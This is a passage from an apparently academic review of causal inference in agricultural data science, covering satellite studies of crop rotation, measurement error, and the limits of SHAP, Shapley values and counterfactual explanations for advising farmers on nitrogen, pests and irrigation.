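Tsoumas and colleagues plan to test for parallel trends and to have experts or a recommendation system mark which sprays were well timed. They also want to train a classifier on the sprayed plots and keep as controls only the plots it confidently classes as unsprayed. This should remove many plots with unreported sprays from the control group. It may also remove the best comparisons, because the plots that remain, which look least like sprayed plots, are likely to be those where the pest was never a threat.

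### Crop rotation from space

Crop rotation is a better subject for observational methods, because satellites can record which crop grew where, and the results can be compared with randomized trials. Kluger, Owen and Lobell (2021), in *Combining randomized field experiments with observational satellite data to assess the benefits*, compared corn grown after soybean with corn grown after corn in nine states of the American Corn Belt. They used a causal forest to estimate the benefit of rotation under different soils and weather, based on satellite estimates of yield from 2000 to 2018 for 180,000 patches of farmland, each 30 metres square. They then compared their estimates with 11 randomized trials.

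The satellite estimates were much too low. The line that best converted them into trial results was

$$\text{benefit in trials} = 0.58 + 1.75 \times \text{satellite estimate},$$

in t/ha, with a wide interval of 0.37 to 3.12 for the slope. After this correction the average benefit across the region was 1.02 t/ha, which implies that the uncorrected average was only about 0.25. In some areas the satellite estimates were negative, and Kluger and colleagues suspect that many of these simply have the wrong sign.

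They also tested how well each source predicted the benefit at a trial site left out of the calculation. The typical error was 0.99 t/ha for the satellite estimates alone, 0.84 for the average of the handful of other trials, and 0.73 for the satellite estimates corrected with those trials. Combining the two sources was therefore modestly better than using the trials alone. Adding a single weather variable to the trials, rainfall early in the year, reduced the error almost as much, to 0.77, although the team found that variable by trying several.

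Part of the gap comes from fertilizer, which the satellites do not record. Crops need less nitrogen after soybeans, and advisers tell farmers to apply less, but the trials usually applied the same amount to both rotations. Kluger and colleagues call fertilizer an unmeasured confounder. *Precrop Payoffs*, a later study involving two of those three researchers, treats it as a mediator, because the farmer chooses the crop sequence first and cuts the fertilizer as a result. Each description suits a different question. The trials give the right answer for a farmer who would rotate and keep the nitrogen rate unchanged, but for one who would also cut nitrogen, the relevant figures are the smaller yield gain and the money saved.

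*Precrop Payoffs* extends the method to 36 combinations of crop sequence and country in the United States, Canada, France and northeastern China. Rotation raised yields in most of them. The average benefit of a simple two-crop rotation was about 3.7 times as large as the further gain from moving to a more varied one. The confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is very large, but they reflect only chance variation, and adding more fields would not reduce any confounding.

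Two of the negative estimates probably have different causes. In Canada, corn and soybean seemed to do worse after pasture. About 64% of those fields had switched out of pasture only once in ten years, so most were probably ploughed-up grazing land, which tends to be poorer. The estimate is therefore probably confounded by land quality. In the United States, winter wheat seemed to do worse after soybean. The study suggests that this effect is real, because farmers often harvest soybeans too late to sow wheat on time. Some trials sow both plots on the same date, so they would miss this effect. If the explanation is right, an observational estimate can be closer than those trials to what a farmer would experience. The evidence from trials is mixed, and one in Ontario found that wheat yielded more after soybean.

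Satellites should have the greatest advantage over trials in studying the effect of weather, because the 11 trials cover few climates. According to Kluger and colleagues, the corrected benefit for corn falls from 1.18 t/ha in the coolest fifth of the data to 0.84 t/ha in the hottest. However, the correction only rescales and shifts the satellite estimates, so the pattern comes from the satellites. If farmers in hot areas cut their nitrogen more sharply after soybean, the effect of that difference would remain in the corrected map.

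### Errors in the measurements

The yield maps in the corn study are estimates from a model trained on simulated crops to relate yield to greenness and weather, then applied to satellite images. For corn, the maps explained 67% of the variation in yield between counties but only 40% between individual patches, where the typical error was 2.45 t/ha. For soybean, they explained 63% between counties and 27% between patches.

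Random errors in the outcome mostly average out, even when they are larger than the effect. If the effect is about 1 t/ha and each patch has an independent error of 2.45 t/ha, the errors add only about 0.035 t/ha of uncertainty to the difference between two groups of 10,000 patches. Errors related to the practice are more serious. Suppose a practice adds 1.0 t/ha, of which 0.6 comes from a larger canopy and 0.4 from heavier grains that form after the crop has passed its greenest. A map based on peak greenness would show a gain of about 0.6, however many fields it covered. It would also show a gain for a practice that made leaves greener without adding grain. *Precrop Payoffs* uses peak greenness as its outcome and converts it to yield with county statistics, so its yield estimates depend on greenness and yield moving together when the crop sequence changes, as they do from county to county.

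Mistakes about the practice do harm even when they are random. Suppose 800 of 1,000 corn fields followed soybean and 200 followed corn, and the crop map misreads last year's crop on 5% of each. The map would then show 230 fields of corn after corn, but 40 of them, or 17%, would really be rotated. Of the 770 fields it showed as rotated, 10 would not be. If rotation adds 1.0 t/ha, the comparison would give

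$$(1 - 0.17 - 0.01) \times 1.0 \approx 0.8 \text{ t/ha}.$$

An error rate of 5% has removed almost a fifth of the effect, because mislabelled fields from the large group swamp the small one.

Data can also be too coarse to show a practice. In their study of Flanders from 2010 to 2020, Giannarakis and colleagues found that rotation had no significant effect on plant productivity, and that growing a greater variety of crops in the landscape had a small negative effect. They measured rotation by how much the share of each crop changed from year to year within squares 500 metres wide. If two fields of equal size in the same square swap maize and wheat, both have rotated, but the shares stay the same and the square counts as having no rotation. The study may therefore have missed an effect of rotation because its measure leaves out swaps within a square.

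### No detectable effect on soil carbon

Soil carbon is harder to study than yield because it changes slowly. Giannarakis, Lorilla and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing Sustainable Agriculture with Causal Machine Learning*, asked whether an environmental farming programme in Lithuania had raised the carbon content of the topsoil. They compared fields enrolled in 2020 and 2021 with other fields, using double machine learning to adjust for climate. The estimated effects, in percentage points of soil carbon, were 0.06 on perennial pasture (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34), −0.08 on simple pasture (−0.42 to 0.26) and −0.09 on winter wheat (−0.63 to 0.45).

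None of these differs significantly from zero, but the intervals are too wide to show that the programme failed. If a soil contained 2% carbon and the programme raised that amount by a hundredth each year, the gain after two years would be 0.04 percentage points. The standard error of the most precise estimate was 0.14. A gain of 0.04 would be a respectable result for the programme, but the study would almost certainly have missed it.

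Timing is a further problem, because clouds limited the team to one satellite-based estimate of carbon per field for the whole period from 2017 to 2021. The value for a field enrolled in 2020 may come partly from images taken before the farmer changed anything. The researchers plan to extend the treatment period to all five years to match the carbon estimates. But with only one carbon value per field, they still could not tell whether the programme had raised the carbon or whether farmers had enrolled land that was already richer or poorer in carbon. They would need one measurement before enrolment and another several years later.

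## Feature attributions: what they say about a model and about a field

In many studies of farm data, researchers train a model to predict yield or soil carbon instead of estimating effects. They then compute feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. The inputs with the highest scores are not necessarily the causes of good and bad harvests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics behind these scores, calls treating them as evidence of causes a pervasive failure in applied papers.

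### Shuffling one input at a time

Permutation importance is the simplest common score. The analyst measures the model's accuracy on test data, shuffles one input's values among the test fields, and measures the accuracy again. Shuffling breaks any link between that input and the outcome, so the loss of accuracy shows how much the model relied on the input.

In the two-soil district, a model given both soil and nitrogen forecasts all four yields exactly. Shuffling nitrogen raises its mean squared error from zero to about 0.63, and shuffling soil raises it to 3.25, so soil is about five times as important as nitrogen to this model. This importance score has no sign, so a fertilizer that reduced yields by the same amounts would be equally important. The score also depends on how much the input varies. If every farmer had applied the extra dose, shuffling nitrogen would change nothing, and its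 importance would be zero however strongly the wheat responded to it.

### Dividing one forecast among its inputs

SHAP, probably the most popular attribution method, explains single forecasts. It uses the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average forecast over all fields and reveals one field's measurements one at a time, noting how far each one moves the forecast. The order makes a difference, so each input's score is its mean contribution over all possible orders. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, write this for $n$ inputs as

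$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup i) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs revealed before input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected forecast when only those are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the field's forecast and the average forecast.

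Now suppose nobody recorded the soil. The model forecasts 6.9 t/ha with the extra nitrogen and 7.4 without it, and the average forecast is 7.15. Nitrogen is the only input, so its score on a fertilized field is 6.9 − 7.15 = −0.25 t/ha. This score correctly describes the model, which forecasts lower yields for fields with the extra dose, but it is wrong about the field, because the dose actually raises yield by 1.0 t/ha on average.

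The size of a SHAP score is also easy to misread, because SHAP compares a field with the average field, and half of the fields in the district had the dose. If a lottery had assigned the nitrogen, the model would forecast 7.5 t/ha with the dose and 6.5 without it, and a fertilized field would score +0.5, which is half the true effect. An effect should instead be compared with the difference between the scores with and without the dose. That difference is 1.0 under the lottery and −0.5 when the farmers choose, the same as in the raw comparison of yields. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several misreadings from published papers, including the claim that increasing an input by one unit would change the prediction by the value of its score, which is generally untrue even of the model.

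### When a score matches an effect

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues explain in SHAP's own documentation (*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*) that an ordinary predictive model captures an input's effect if that input is independent of both the other inputs and any unmeasured confounders. They note that this rarely happens naturally, although experiments can produce it.

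In their example, a simulated business wants customers to renew a subscription. The sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, much as the farmers gave more nitrogen to poor soil. The model therefore links discounts with leaving, although in the simulation a discount makes people slightly more likely to stay. Advertising doesn't affect renewal, but it gets a high score because it is correlated with several things that do. Double machine learning removed the false effect of advertising, whose confounders were in the data. It could not correct the estimate for discounts, because the data did not include how much each customer needed the product.

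An input with no effect on the outcome can even receive a higher attribution than any of the real causes. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove this with an example in which three variables contribute equally to an outcome and also to a fourth variable. A farming equivalent would be rain, sunlight and soil quality affecting both wheat yield and the height of the grass at the edge of the field. Mowing the grass would not change the yield. But when Shapley values divide up the R² of a regression (the share of variance it explains), grass height gets 0.26 and each real cause gets 0.16. The regression explains 75% of the variance with or without grass height.

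### Causal Shapley values

The definition of $v(S)$ leaves open what to assume about the inputs that are still unknown. Marginal Shapley values average over their values in all fields. Conditional Shapley values average only over fields that share the known measurements. Heskes and colleagues propose causal Shapley values, which average over what would happen if someone *set* the known inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathsf{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right].$$

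Suppose the model uses both soil and nitrogen as inputs. For a fertilized field on poor soil, it forecasts 6.5 t/ha, which is 0.65 t/ha below the average. The three versions divide this difference as follows.

| Version | Forecast knowing only nitrogen | Forecast knowing only soil | Score of nitrogen | Score of soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 7.5 | 5.75 | +0.55 | −1.20 |
| Conditional | 6.9 | 6.2 | +0.03 | −0.68 |
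| Causal | 7.5 | 6.2 | +0.33 | −0.98 |

The conditional version gives nitrogen almost no credit because a field with the extra dose probably has poor soil, which nearly cancels the dose's benefit. In the causal version, setting the nitrogen does not change the soil, so the expected forecast is 7.5. Poor soil, however, leads 80% of farmers to apply the dose, so the expected forecast for poor soil is 6.2.

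The dose adds 1.5 t/ha on this field, and none of the scores equals that. The difference between the causal scores with and without the dose doesn't equal the true effect either. It is 1.25 t/ha on poor soil and 0.75 on good soil, but the true effects are 1.5 and 0.5. This happens because nitrogen raises yield more on poor soil, and the Shapley formula splits the credit for this interaction equally between nitrogen and soil. If the dose cost the same as 0.6 t of grain per hectare, a farmer using these differences would apply it on good soil and lose money. The difference between the model's forecasts with and without the dose gives the correct effect on both soils.

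Mediators cause a similar difficulty. In the earlier greenness example, 10 kg of nitrogen added 0.2 t/ha by growing a greener canopy. Suppose a model takes both nitrogen and greenness as inputs but forecasts yield from greenness alone. For a field with 10 kg more nitrogen than average and correspondingly greener leaves, the marginal score of nitrogen is zero. Its causal score is 0.1, because the formula again splits the credit. An asymmetric version of the causal score, which always reveals causes before their effects, gives nitrogen the full 0.2 and greenness nothing. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the symmetric and asymmetric versions depends on the context. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related score as strictly isolating the total causal effect of an intervention. That description is too strong, because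 the score also gives nitrogen only 0.1 here.

Causal Shapley values also need causal knowledge. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires at least a partial causal order of the inputs, such as soil before nitrogen and nitrogen before greenness. For inputs with no clear order, the analyst must decide whether they influence each other or share a common cause. The method explains the model's forecast, so nitrogen would still get −0.25 in a model without soil data.

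Witter and colleagues compute the do-Shapley value, which uses the outcome itself in place of the forecast. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, state that it requires a known causal graph and data from which the effect of setting every combination of inputs can be worked out. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, but Witter and colleagues proved that it is enough to check whether the effect of each input alone can be worked out. If the graph of the two-soil district showed soil as an unmeasured confounder, nitrogen would fail this check and the analyst would get no score, which is better than a misleading one. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data instead, so it depends on the assumptions of causal discovery.

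### Simulated maize with known causes

Attributions are hard to check in real fields because nobody knows all the true causes of yield. *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models* (Sweet, Müller and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using maize yields from LPJmL, a crop simulation model whose equations the team could consult. The team trained random forests on 37 measures of climate to predict how far each yield departed from its trend, using about 1.5 million combinations of place and year from around the world. They held out the last six years and two whole regions for a final test.

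They evaluated the forests by cross-validation, which here meant splitting the training data into 20 parts and testing a model on each part after training it on the others. The R² was 0.82 when they split the data at random, but only 0.40 on the years and regions they had kept back. A random split puts some places in the test part while their neighbours, with much the same weather and yields, stay in the training part. A forest can then score well without capturing much about how weather affects maize.

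Splitting the data differently also changed which inputs looked important. With random splits, sunlight in the third month *before* sowing had the fifth-highest permutation importance, above sunlight in any month when the maize was growing. The team then grouped the data by climate, so that each forest was tested on conditions unlike those it had trained on. Pre-sowing sunlight fell to the bottom third, and sunlight in the third month after sowing took fifth place. The second ranking is more plausible because, in the simulation, sunlight before sowing can affect the crop only through soil water and temperature. When the team removed all weather data for the third month before sowing, accuracy on the held-out years and regions rose slightly. Rainfall in the second and third months after sowing was important however the team split the data.

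The forests behind the two rankings were almost identical, so the difference came mainly from the test data. Farmers' choices did not cause it, because the simulation left out fertilizer, irrigation and differences in management. Shuffling creates impossible seasons, such as ones with frost days but a minimum temperature well above freezing, but Sweet and colleagues found that this did not explain the different rankings. They suggest that some inputs improve predictions only in climates included in the forest's training data. The ranking from random splits may therefore correctly show what the forest relies on, even though it is the wrong ranking for finding out what affects maize.

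### German wheat in two unusual years

*Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* (Baatz, 2025) ran a similar test with real harvests. It trained many versions of four algorithms on winter wheat yields from German districts, leaving out 2004, when yields were high, and 2018, when they were low. Every model had a positive R² on randomly chosen test data, but on the two excluded years some versions of each algorithm had a negative R², meaning their forecasts were worse than using the mean. Few models beat a baseline that used only each district's average yield.

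Baatz computed SHAP scores for the random forests and for XGBoost, including the versions that had failed. The failed versions' feature rankings still looked credible. The scores from the two algorithms were also strongly correlated, so comparing them would not have reliably revealed the failures.

In the models that failed, a few inputs tended to have high SHAP scores, which Baatz attributes to spurious correlations. These models also tended to have fewer inputs, which may explain part of the pattern, because SHAP scores add up to a fixed total and each input's share is larger when there are fewer of them. The models were also tested on only two years, both exceptional, and might do better in ordinary ones.

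Passing such a test would not make the scores causal. A model without soil data can forecast next year's yields well if the farmers keep their habits, but its nitrogen score will still be misleading.

### Portraits that predict soil carbon

Soil mappers predict soil properties across an area from measurements at sampled points and data such as elevation, rainfall and satellite images. They often interpret the most important inputs as causes of soil formation. To show the danger of this interpretation, Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019), in *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*, replaced these inputs with 41 portraits, mostly of soil scientists. They laid the portraits over a map of soil carbon and trained a random forest on 500 points to predict carbon from the shades of the portraits.

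At 1,000 other points, the predictions had a concordance of 0.67 with the map, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team considers this similar to the accuracy of existing soil maps. The most important input was the portrait of the soil scientist Alex McBratney. Its importance score was more than four times that of the least important input.

The portraits can predict soil carbon because their shading and soil carbon both vary smoothly across the area. The 41 shades at a location identify it almost as well as coordinates would. With 500 training points in the area, a test point typically has one within about 5 km, so the random forest can predict its carbon from nearby values, but the rules it learns would be useless in a neighbouring area.

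Rentschler and Scholten (2025), in *A note on spurious correlations and explainable machine learning*, tested the portraits on a larger scale. Their dataset, *Soil mapping data for spatial modeling of soil organic carbon* (2025), covers 334 areas across Europe, each with two greyscale versions of the portraits, for a total of 668 cases. Concordance ranged from 0.16 to 0.91. The first result was therefore not limited to one map, although the portraits predicted carbon poorly in some areas.

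A farmer could use such a map to find where carbon is low, but not to decide how to raise it. Zhang and Wadoux (2026), in *Can Digital Soil Mapping Be Causal?*, point out that interpreting important inputs involves a causal assumption that soil mappers rarely state and even more rarely justify. In a global dataset, they found that soil carbon fell as temperature rose among places with similar vegetation, but increased with temperature when they averaged across the vegetation groups. The apparent influence of temperature therefore depends on what else is in the model. They argue that causal soil mapping is possible if models represent the processes that form soil, but they doubt that it should be a main goal, since soil mapping's strength is prediction.

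### What attributions are good for

Attributions help developers find out what a model relies on. If a field's identification number or a measurement taken after harvest scores highest in a yield model, something is wrong with the data. An agronomist who saw that extra nitrogen scored −0.25 would suspect a missing confounder. The importance of pre-sowing sunlight was a similar warning, and the forests predicted slightly better without that month's weather.

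This kind of check catches a wrong answer only when the answer looks implausible. If the farmers had given the dose to 80 good fields and 20 poor ones, nitrogen would have scored +1.25, compared with +0.5 if the dose had been assigned by lottery. Few agronomists would question a positive score for fertilizer. It is therefore easier to discredit a model with attributions than to confirm one.

Feature attributions can also suggest experiments. Wadoux and colleagues recommend using important inputs to form hypotheses about the soil, which researchers can then test. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (2023), similarly regards causal graphs extracted from predictive models as starting points, because accurate prediction does not guarantee a good explanation. On a farm, a high score might be a reason to try a practice on a few strips of a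 field, but a low score is a poor reason not to try it, since a model that includes greenness can give nitrogen a score of zero.

### From a soybean ranking to irrigation advice

Some yield studies base advice directly on the feature ranking. Cheema, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Ineterpretable Machine Learning for Soybean Yield Prediction with SHAP-Based Insights*, trained ten models on soybean yields from 1,045 counties in 12 American states between 1980 and 2018. The best model, a random forest, had a typical error of 5.07 bushels per acre, or about 0.34 t/ha. Rainfall, maximum temperature and sunlight had the highest SHAP scores. The study presents its results as a basis for decisions about irrigation, efficient input use and climate adaptation.

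The data include weekly weather, soil properties and the share of fields planted by each week, but not irrigation or fertilizer. The soil properties include total nitrogen, which is different from the amount a farmer applies. The model therefore cannot compare irrigated fields with unirrigated ones, or fields with more and less fertilizer. Anyone using it to advise on irrigation would have to assume that pumped water has the same effect as rain, although rain also brings clouds and can delay fieldwork.

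Leaving out irrigation can also distort the score for rain. Suppose wet counties yield 50 bushels per acre, while dry counties yield 35 without irrigation and 55 with it. If 80% of the dry counties irrigate, dry counties average 51 bushels, one more than the wet ones. A model without irrigation data would associate rain with slightly lower yield and give it little importance, although irrigation adds 20 bushels in a dry county. Rain ranked high in the actual study, so irrigation did not hide its influence completely, but the ranking doesn't show how much was hidden.

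The order of the weather variables is also uncertain. The random forest's built-in importance score ranked vapour pressure first, while SHAP ranked it below rainfall, temperature and sunlight. These variables tend to vary together, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Yields also rose over the 39 years, mainly because of better seed and management, according to Cheema and colleagues. The model could attribute some of that increase to any weather variable that rose over the same period.

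The SHAP scores could help researchers choose where to study irrigation, such as counties where low rainfall lowers the forecast most. To estimate how much yield another 25 mm of water would add, they would need either a trial that waters some strips and not others, or irrigation records and a good account of why some farmers irrigate.

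## Explaining one field's result and what would have changed it

After a bad harvest, a grower wants to know what would have made it better. Researchers answer this in two different ways, both called "counterfactual". A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a model's inputs that would have changed a particular prediction. A structural counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular field if someone had acted differently.

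Write $x^F$ for the field's measurements and $h$ for a predictive model that sorts fields into classes, such as "pest" and "no pest". The counterfactual explanation is

$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x}\ \text{dist}(x, x^F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \neq h(x^F).$$

This formula does not refer to the crop. The usual version of the search also assumes that each input can change independently of the others, as *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, suggest that "contrastive" would be a better name for the explanations this search produces, since they use no causal knowledge. A structural counterfactual, by contrast, must be consistent with what happened in the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the outcome under a different intervention,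 given what was observed, with all other external factors held fixed.

### From a bollworm forecast to advice

Tsoumas and colleagues propose using counterfactual explanations as pest advice. Their model would use satellite data and weather forecasts to predict whether the cotton bollworm will be present at the next time step. If it predicts the pest, a search would find the smallest change in the inputs that switches the prediction to "absent", and the farmer would receive that change as a recommended action.

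The model's inputs are the problem. *Pest Presence Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nanushi, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier model of this type, built from 526 trap inspections in northern Greece. With the threshold for harmful presence set at 10 moths per inspection, the model was right 75% of the time. Its most important inputs were the catches at the last two inspections, followed by the minimum air temperature, with the date, a greenness index and humidity close behind.

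A search through these inputs might find that slightly lower humidity would have flipped the prediction, but farmers can't control the humidity over a cotton field. Greenness is harder to interpret because a change in it could be a cause or a result of fewer bollworms. Nanushi and colleagues include vegetation indices because the state of the crop influences the pest and the pest damages the crop. The past catches are the easiest input to change. A pheromone trap with a worn-out lure catches fewer moths, which could change the prediction to "absent" without reducing the number of caterpillars on the cotton.

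At one trap in late June, the model wrongly predicted absence with a probability of 0.509, although moth numbers were at a peak. The previous inspection, four days earlier, had found no moths. Because the probability was so close to 0.5, a tiny change in one of several inputs would have corrected the prediction without affecting whether moths were present.

According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), one easily overlooked assumption is that a change in an input clearly corresponds to a real-world action. A few input changes here might, since irrigation changes soil moisture. But spraying, the action the farmer is most likely considering, is not an input to either model, so the search could never recommend it.

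### Searching for actions instead of readings

Karimi and colleagues work on algorithmic recourse, which means telling people how to reverse an unfavourable decision by a model. Their main example is a refused loan. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. If only the salary changes, it has to rise to $100,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a rise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and

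$$85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000.$$

An explanation that ignores the link between salary and savings recommends a raise two and a half times as large as necessary. Ignoring such links can also lead to advice that has no effect. In another example, a team wants to increase the yield of its rice paddy and can choose the location. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground, but 100 metres of elevation also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may be no better after the move.

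They therefore search over interventions $A$ in a causal model:

$$A^{*} \in \arg\min_{A}\ \text{cost}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x^{A}) \neq h(x^F),$$

where $x^{A}$ stands for the measurements this case would have after the action, including everything the action changes further down the causal graph. The search can also distinguish inputs that nobody can change, inputs that change only through their causes, and inputs that someone can set. On a wheat field these might be the slope of the land, the greenness of the crop and the nitrogen rate.

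In the earlier greenness example, 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare raised the NDVI by 0.02 and the yield by 0.2 t/ha. Suppose a model forecasts yield from greenness alone, flags any field forecast below 6 t/ha, and puts one field at 5.8. The counterfactual explanation is that the field would not have been flagged if its NDVI had been 0.02 higher. Given the causal graph, Karimi's search would instead recommend 10 kg more nitrogen per hectare, which the farmer can apply.

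However, the search is still for actions that change the model's *prediction*. If the graph included green paint as a cause of the satellite reading, and paint was cheaper than nitrogen, the search would recommend paint. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call this gaming the predictor. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms, and a visitor could get in by taking cough drops. Their method requires the action to improve the real outcome with a chosen probability, which restricts the search to causes of that outcome and rules out both paint and cough drops.

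They tested this on simulated people, for whom they knew the true causal model. In the three settings where gaming was possible, counterfactual explanations and Karimi's causal recourse led to real improvement in almost none of the cases. When the model judged programming skill, for instance, both methods recommended that applicants tune their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which takes more effort but makes applicants better programmers. Most existing methods still don't account for whether the recommended change improves the true outcome, according to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

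The distinction matters even more on a farm than at a bank, because an applicant who changes only the model's output still gets the loan, but changing a pest forecast doesn't remove the pest. Karimi and colleagues also concede that the true causal model is rarely known. A team with a trustworthy causal model of the bollworm could directly calculate how spraying would affect the insects, and would have little need to work out what would change the forecast.

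### Why parts of a wheat field respond differently to nitrogen

Researchers at Montana State University have used counterfactual explanations to study the nitrogen response. In *Improved Yield Prediction of Winter Wheat*, Morales, Sheppard and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict the August yield of each 10 by 10 metre cell from eight measurements from March. These were the nitrogen rate, precipitation, two satellite radar signals and four descriptions of the terrain. In *Generation of Site-specific Nitrogen Response Curves for Winter Wheat using Deep Learning*, Morales, Sheppard and colleagues (2022) obtained a response curve from a network of this kind by running it repeatedly with nitrogen rates from 0 to 150 pounds per acre (168 kg/ha) and keeping the other inputs fixed.

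Morales and Sheppard (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Neural Networks Used to Create Fertilizer Management Zones*, then grouped the cells of two fields into zones with similarly shaped curves. For each cell, an algorithm looked for the smallest change in the inputs other than nitrogen that would move the cell firmly into another zone. In the most responsive zone of the first field, that change was to terrain position alone in 53% of cases and to slope alone in 33%. In the least responsive zone, it was to one of the radar signals in half of cases. In the second field, the most common change in every zone was to slope alone.

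This is a reasonable way to form hypotheses about the land. Fertilizer runs off steep ground more easily, so slope could well change how much the wheat gains from it. But a farmer can't do much with the result, because leveling a wheat field to improve its nitrogen response isn't practical. Morales and Sheppard also interpret the radar signal as soil moisture, but the roughness of the ground affects it too.

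Some of the altered cells couldn't exist. Slope and terrain position are both calculated from elevation, so a cell can't become flatter while it and its neighbours stay at the same height. The search can change several inputs together, but in most of its explanations it changed only one.

More fundamentally, the curves may not show the effect of nitrogen at all. The 2024 paper assumes that the network has captured the underlying causal structure, but good yield forecasts don't establish that. If the network is wrong about steep ground, the search will correctly explain a difference that exists only in the network. Morales and Sheppard (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Neural Network-Generated Response Curves*, tested an earlier version of the search on synthetic data, where its ranking of the inputs matched the equation behind the data. That is good evidence that the search works,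 but not that the response curves for real fields are correct.

Morales and Sheppard have since become less satisfied with counterfactual explanations, writing in *Learning Parametric Nitrogen Fertilizer Response Curves Using Neuro Symbolic Regression* (2026) that these don't give a thorough understanding of how the response behaves mathematically. They look for an explicit formula for each zone instead. The formulas fit better than the standard curves, but they are fitted to the network's output, so any error in the network's nitrogen response carries over.

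### Recomputing one field's season

A structural counterfactual needs an equation for the outcome. Suppose wheat yield in t/ha follows

$$Y = 4 + 0.02\,N\,(1 - 0.5\,D) - D + U,$$

where $N$ is the nitrogen rate in kg/ha and $D$ is 1 in a drought and 0 otherwise. $U$ is the unexplained remainder, which covers everything else about this field in this season, such as its soil and pests, and averages zero over all fields. A drought takes away a tonne per hectare and also halves the benefit of nitrogen.

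One field received 100 kg of nitrogen, went through a drought and yielded 3.5 t/ha. To find what it would have yielded with 150 kg, Karimi and colleagues use three steps that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the remainder. Without $U$, the equation gives 4 + 1 − 1 = 4.0 t/ha. The field yielded 3.5, so $U = -0.5$.
2. Change the cause. Set $N$ to 150 and leave the drought and the remainder as they were.
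3. Recompute the outcome. The yield is 4 + 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.0 t/ha.

The same steps give the yield without the drought, and with both changes.

| | 100 kg of nitrogen | 150 kg of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | 3.5 t/ha (observed) | 4.0 t/ha |
| No drought | 5.5 t/ha | 6.5 t/ha |

The first step makes the answer specific to this field. Fields with 150 kg of nitrogen average 4.5 t/ha in a drought, but this field yielded 0.5 t/ha less than the average for its nitrogen and weather. The equation assumes that whatever held it back would also have done so with more nitrogen.

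That assumption is very hard to test. Suppose the remainder comes entirely from soil type, which nobody recorded, and half of the fields are sandy and half are clay. Sandy fields might yield 0.5 t/ha less than the average in every season, or they might yield 0.5 t/ha less in a drought but 0.5 t/ha more in a normal season, when clay gets waterlogged. In both cases, half of the fields are 0.5 t/ha above the average and half are 0.5 t/ha below it in each kind of season. Data with only one season's yield from each field would therefore look identical in both cases, even in a huge randomized trial that relieved the drought on some fields. But if this field is sandy, it would have yielded 5.5 t/ha without the drought in the first case and 6.5 t/ha in the second, so the drought reduced its yield by either 2.0 or 3.0 t/ha. A soil map or several years of records from the same fields could help show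 which case is right.

König and colleagues' recourse method has the same limit. It needs the full set of equations to tailor advice to one individual. If there are no hidden confounders, it can still use a causal graph alone to estimate how often an action helps among similar individuals, which corresponds to a field-specific effect.

### Dividing the loss between drought and nitrogen

Under the original equation, the field would have yielded 3.0 t/ha more with both extra nitrogen and no drought. Extra nitrogen alone would have added 0.5 t/ha and escaping the drought alone would have added 2.0 t/ha, for a total of 2.5 t/ha. The remaining 0.5 t/ha comes from combining the two changes, because 50 kg of nitrogen adds twice as much grain when there is enough water.

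The loss therefore has no unique division between drought and nitrogen. If we add the nitrogen first, it accounts for 0.5 t/ha and ending the drought accounts for 2.5. If we remove the drought first, that accounts for 2.0 and the nitrogen for 1.0. The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to explain forecasts, splits the interaction equally and assigns 2.25 to drought and 0.75 to nitrogen, but nothing about wheat requires an equal split.

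Drought accounts for 67%, 75% or 83% of the loss, depending on the convention. The choice could matter for an insurance policy that covers drought but not under-fertilizing. The drought reduced the yield by 2.0 t/ha on the field as the farmer managed it, but would have reduced it by 2.5 t/ha if the field had received the full 150 kg. Both numbers are correct, so the contract has to specify which one the insurer pays for.

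### What the grower is comparing the harvest with

The total of 3.0 t/ha also depends on comparing the harvest with a drought-free season and 150 kg of nitrogen. The grower may have a different comparison in mind, such as last year's harvest. If last year had no drought but the same nitrogen rate and the same remainder, the field yielded 5.5 t/ha then, and drought explains the entire fall of 2.0 t/ha since.

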